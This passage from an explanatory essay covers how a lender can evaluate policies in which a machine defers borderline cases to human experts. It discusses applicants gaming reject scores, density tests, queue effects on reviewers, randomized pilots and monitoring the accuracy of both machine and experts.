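The estimate applies only at the cutoff, so it is more useful for deciding whether to move the cutoff than for judging the whole policy. A positive effect means that deferring slightly more cases would help, and the effect should be zero at the coverage where accuracy is highest. On the simulated data, the effect was −36 points at 20% coverage and +49 points at 60%, and accuracy was highest between those two levels. Most estimates on the real data were inconclusive, partly because few cases lie near any cutoff. One exception was hate speech at 90% coverage, where the estimated effect for one method was 35 points.

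### When applicants move across the cutoff

Suppose 100 applications have reject scores just below the cutoff and 100 have scores just above it. The machine decides the first group and gets 70 right, while the officer decides the second and gets 80 right, so the estimated effect of deferring is 10 percentage points. Then 50 applicants from just below the cutoff change a detail to reach the officer. The machine would have gotten 45 of these cases right, but the officer gets only 25 right. The machine now gets 25 of its remaining 50 cases right, or 50%, and the officer gets 105 of 150 right, or 70%. The estimated effect has doubled to 20 points, even though the total number of correct decisions has fallen from 150 to 130.

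The continuity assumption has failed because different kinds of people now lie on the two sides of the cutoff. In this example, the counts show the problem: 150 applications lie just above the cutoff and only 50 just below it. A density test checks for such a jump. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes a simple version, which counts the cases within a narrow range on each side and calculates how likely the split would be if a fair coin had assigned each case to a side. A split at least as uneven as 150 to 50 would happen less than once in a billion tries.

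*Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) proposes a test that compares the gaps between the scores closest to the cutoff on one side with those on the other. Smaller gaps mean that scores are more crowded. The user only has to choose how many scores to include, and the test doesn't need the strong smoothness assumptions of the standard 2008 test.

The density of scores can jump at a cutoff even when nobody has gamed the system. Palomba and colleagues ran density tests on their own data, and the galaxy data failed at most cutoffs because nearly all the reject scores were close to one value. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) notes that a smooth density is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

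The test can also miss manipulation when equal numbers of people move in opposite directions across the cutoff. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) gives the example of one teacher who lifts some students over a cutoff while another pushes others below it. Similarly, if 50 weak applicants moved toward the officer and 50 strong ones moved away from her, each side would still have 100 applications. The earlier deferral band example had the same problem when the expert accepted half of the cases, because the deferred share stayed at the expected 20%.

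A lender can therefore also compare applicants on either side of the cutoff on something they couldn't have changed, such as last year's income according to tax records. If that income jumps at the cutoff, people have probably moved across it. Palomba and colleagues recommend this check, but their demonstration used simulated coin flips instead of a real characteristic, and those would show no jump however many people had moved.

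If the checks find manipulation, the lender may still be able to calculate a range for the effect. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019), a study of blood donors, takes this approach. The method works only if the lender can infer from the observed scores how they would have been distributed without manipulation.

### What hiding the reject score achieves

An applicant can stop just above the cutoff only if he knows both the cutoff and his own reject score. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) links a smooth density of scores to people's imprecise control over them. An applicant may know that unusual applications go to the officer and make his own look more unusual. But the reject score often depends on both the machine's confidence and an estimate of the officer's accuracy, and he can see neither. Some applicants will overshoot and others will fall short,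 so the distribution of scores stays smooth around the cutoff. Comparing applications just above and just below the cutoff therefore remains fair for the applications that people actually submit.

Hiding the score doesn't keep behavior from changing, though. If a hundred unqualified applicants raise their reject scores by varying amounts, the density test may detect nothing, even though the officer receives many of them. If a lender's data pass the test, she has some reason to trust her estimate at the cutoff, but she can't conclude that her original forecast still holds. Secrecy also does little to stop manipulation by employees who can see the score. In Colombia and New York, officials and teachers who could set scores directly produced the sharpest jumps in density.

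### Two parts of the total effect

Let *A*(*g*, *b*) be the system's accuracy under policy *g* when people behave in way *b*. Write 0 for no deferral, *b*₀ for how people behave without it and *b*₁ for how they behave with it. The total effect of the policy then splits into two parts:

*A*(*g*, *b*₁) − *A*(0, *b*₀) = [*A*(*g*, *b*₀) − *A*(0, *b*₀)] + [*A*(*g*, *b*₁) − *A*(*g*, *b*₀)].

The first part is the effect with behavior fixed, which old records can predict. The second is the effect of changed behavior.

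Suppose that a machine deciding every case is right 90% of the time, and that the lender then defers a fifth of the cases:

| Cases | Share | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| Expert decides | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 93% | 91.2% |

The lender expected to gain 3 points but gained only 1.2, so changed behavior reduced the gain by 1.8 points. The expert's decline accounts for 1 point of that (5 points on a fifth of the cases) and the machine's for 0.8 (1 point on four fifths). The machine's drop from 95% to 94% is much harder to notice than the expert's, but it does nearly as much damage. It could happen if people who would once have gone to the expert changed their features so that the machine accepted them.

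Changed behavior can also help. In the Serengeti study, people were 3.5 points more accurate when they knew the machine had deferred a picture to them.

The split also works in the other order, with behavior changing first and the expert arriving afterwards. Her contribution is then what Palomba and colleagues' method measures, which was 5 points in the example with 1,000 applications. But the machine alone would have got 865 of the changed applications right, compared with 915 before, so the change in behavior had already lowered accuracy by 5 points.

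Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, proves an exact version of the split for policies that give people a treatment. The example is a subsidized program that helps people build a credit history. Applicants might qualify by becoming an authorized user of someone else's credit card, which improves their record but doesn't change how much the program would help them. If τ(*x*) is the benefit to a person with original features *x*, changed behavior alters the total benefit by

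E[τ(*x*) · **1**(*x* doesn't qualify, but the person finds it worthwhile to qualify)].

The change is an improvement if the people who cross the threshold would benefit on average. In Bong's simulation, a rule that accepted everyone with a predicted benefit treated 87% of people and achieved about 55% of the possible gain, because the program harmed many of those who gamed the rule to get in. A higher threshold that took gaming into account achieved about 96%.

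This formula only partly fits deferral because Bong assumes that everyone wants the treatment and that gaming doesn't change its effect. Under deferral, some applicants would rather avoid a loan officer, and gaming can change how accurate the machine is.

### When one deferral delays another

Palomba and colleagues also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of any other. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it occurs when experts have limited time. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). The machine's provisional decision stands while a post waits for review, so mistakes last longer when the queue is long.

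Fixed cutoffs work badly when the numbers of posts and reviewers fluctuate. They defer too many posts on busy days and too few on quiet days, when reviewers have time to catch more of the machine's mistakes. In Lykouris and Weng's method, the machine sends a post to review only if the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the estimated harm from delay, which rises with the number of similar posts already waiting.

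Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to experts. Let *M* be the cost of one more review plus the extra waiting it causes, and let *c*ₑ be the cost of a wrong answer. The model should defer when its chance of being right is below

1 − *M*/*c*ₑ.

Suppose that the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, 10 for a review, and 1 per round for each waiting question, and that the expert finishes a question in half of all rounds. For the last question of the day, *M* is 11 if the queue is empty, so the model should defer if its chance of being right is below 89%. If nine questions are waiting, *M* is 29, and the model should defer only if its chance of being right is below 71%. Earlier in the day, *M* must also include the penalty for delaying questions that haven't arrived yet.

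In a test on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when the expert could clear it every round, but it was essential when she couldn't. Both papers assume that reviewers are always right, so they leave out the mistakes that a heavy workload might cause.

Limited capacity also makes applicants affect one another. In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (2022), a decision-maker can treat only a fixed share of people, so the cutoff depends on how everyone behaves. Suppose a lender always sends the 200 highest reject scores out of 1,000 to her officer. If 50 applicants raise their scores enough to enter that group, 50 others drop out of it without having changed anything. Coverage stays at 80%, so a lender who watched only that figure would not notice the change.

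Small trials can miss such effects. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) gives the example of a college subsidy, which leaves the extra pay that graduates earn unchanged if only a few students receive it, but may shrink that extra pay if everyone receives it and more people graduate. The paper cites research in which ignoring this made the estimated effect wrong by a factor of about ten. Likewise, an officer has plenty of time for each deferred application when a pilot defers one in fifty, but much less if the lender later defers one in five.

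### Randomizing the policy

The result of a randomized trial depends on what the lender randomizes. If she chooses at random which applications go to the officer, applicants gain nothing by making theirs look borderline, so the trial can't show how many would do so under the real policy.

*Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2020) shows how far such a trial can mislead. In its example, a shop earns $10 from each sale, or $5 if the customer uses a coupon. Half of its customers always buy. The other half buy only if they have a coupon, and then only three times in four. At first, only this second group leaves products in online shopping carts. A trial with random coupons shows that a coupon adds $3.75 to the average profit from customers who leave products in their carts and loses $5 on everyone else. The shop might therefore send a coupon to everyone who leaves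 a product in a cart and expect to earn $6.88 per customer. Once customers know the rule, half of those who always buy leave products in their carts too, and the shop earns only $5.63. It would earn slightly more, $5.70, if it sent coupons to only 75% of the customers who left products in their carts, because fewer of those who always buy would then find it worthwhile to do so.

Munro also ran an online experiment. When participants could earn a dollar by correctly answering an optional algebra question, the share who did so rose from 41% to 59%. Among those who said they didn't much like math, it rose from 29% to 48%. A correct answer therefore became a less reliable sign that someone likes math.

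To measure the total effect, the lender has to randomize the policy itself, for instance by introducing deferral in a random half of her branches. Applicants and officers then respond to the policy at their own branch, and the difference between the two halves includes the effects of those responses. If accuracy across branches has a standard deviation of 2 points, she needs roughly 16 branches in total for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted gain of 3 points, but about 90 to detect the actual gain of 1.2. Comparing each branch with its own past results would reduce both numbers. The comparison is not valid if applicants can choose between branches or if one central team of officers serves them all.

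A lender with a single office could instead switch the policy on and off in randomly chosen periods. Munro proposes a version that tries a different rule in each period and uses the average results to choose the next rule. In a simulation with 2,000 people per period, this method quickly came close to the best rule. But it assumes people respond at once to the current rule and forget the previous one. An applicant who learns in March how to reach the officer will still know how in April, when the policy is off, so the comparison may understate the effect of his changed behavior. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare.

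### How long should a pilot last?

People also need time to learn about a branch's policy. In Colombia, the jump in poverty scores kept growing for five years after officials received the formula, so a three-month pilot there would have missed most of it. It makes sense to continue a pilot until the submitted features and the experts' accuracy have stopped changing. It should also run at full scale within each branch, because few applicants will bother to learn about a policy that affects one application in fifty.

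Before the pilot, the lender could have the machine keep deciding every application while the system recorded which ones the rule would have deferred. The officer would then judge a random sample of these, mixed in with her ordinary work, without knowing why she had received them. This estimates the policy's accuracy with behavior fixed, which was 93% in the example. If the pilot later reaches only 91.2%, and nothing else has changed, the difference is the effect of changed behavior.

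### Watching inputs and experts

After the pilot, the lender can compare applicants' features and reject scores with those from before the policy. A recession would probably change many features at once, whereas gaming should mostly affect the ones that applicants can easily change. If she keeps coverage fixed, she should also watch the cutoff, which rises when many people push their reject scores up.

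The cases that the machine decides itself are harder to monitor, because experts normally see only the cases it defers. Saketos and colleagues point out that if a system overestimates the machine's accuracy on some kind of case, it will stop deferring those cases and never get the evidence to correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming that the machine's error rate is about as high as the evidence could support, until enough reviews show otherwise. A lender could instead send a random sample of the machine's cases for checking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the machine's accuracy from 95% to 94%, she would need to check about 8,000 cases before the change and 8,000 after it. To detect the expert's fall from 85% to 80%, about 900 each time would be enough. Both figures assume that she eventually learns the right answer, but she never finds out whether a rejected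 applicant would have repaid.

She could track the experts' accuracy through the day by mixing in old cases whose outcomes she knows. Simple attention checks may not be enough. Mou and colleagues found nine image annotators who had passed such checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The old cases should resemble the new ones, since Pesenti and colleagues found that the mix of cases can change people's answers.

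Monitoring shows that something has changed, but not whether the policy caused the change. If the officers' accuracy falls after a year of deferral, the lender can learn more about the cause by checking whether accuracy also fell in a few branches that she kept without deferral.
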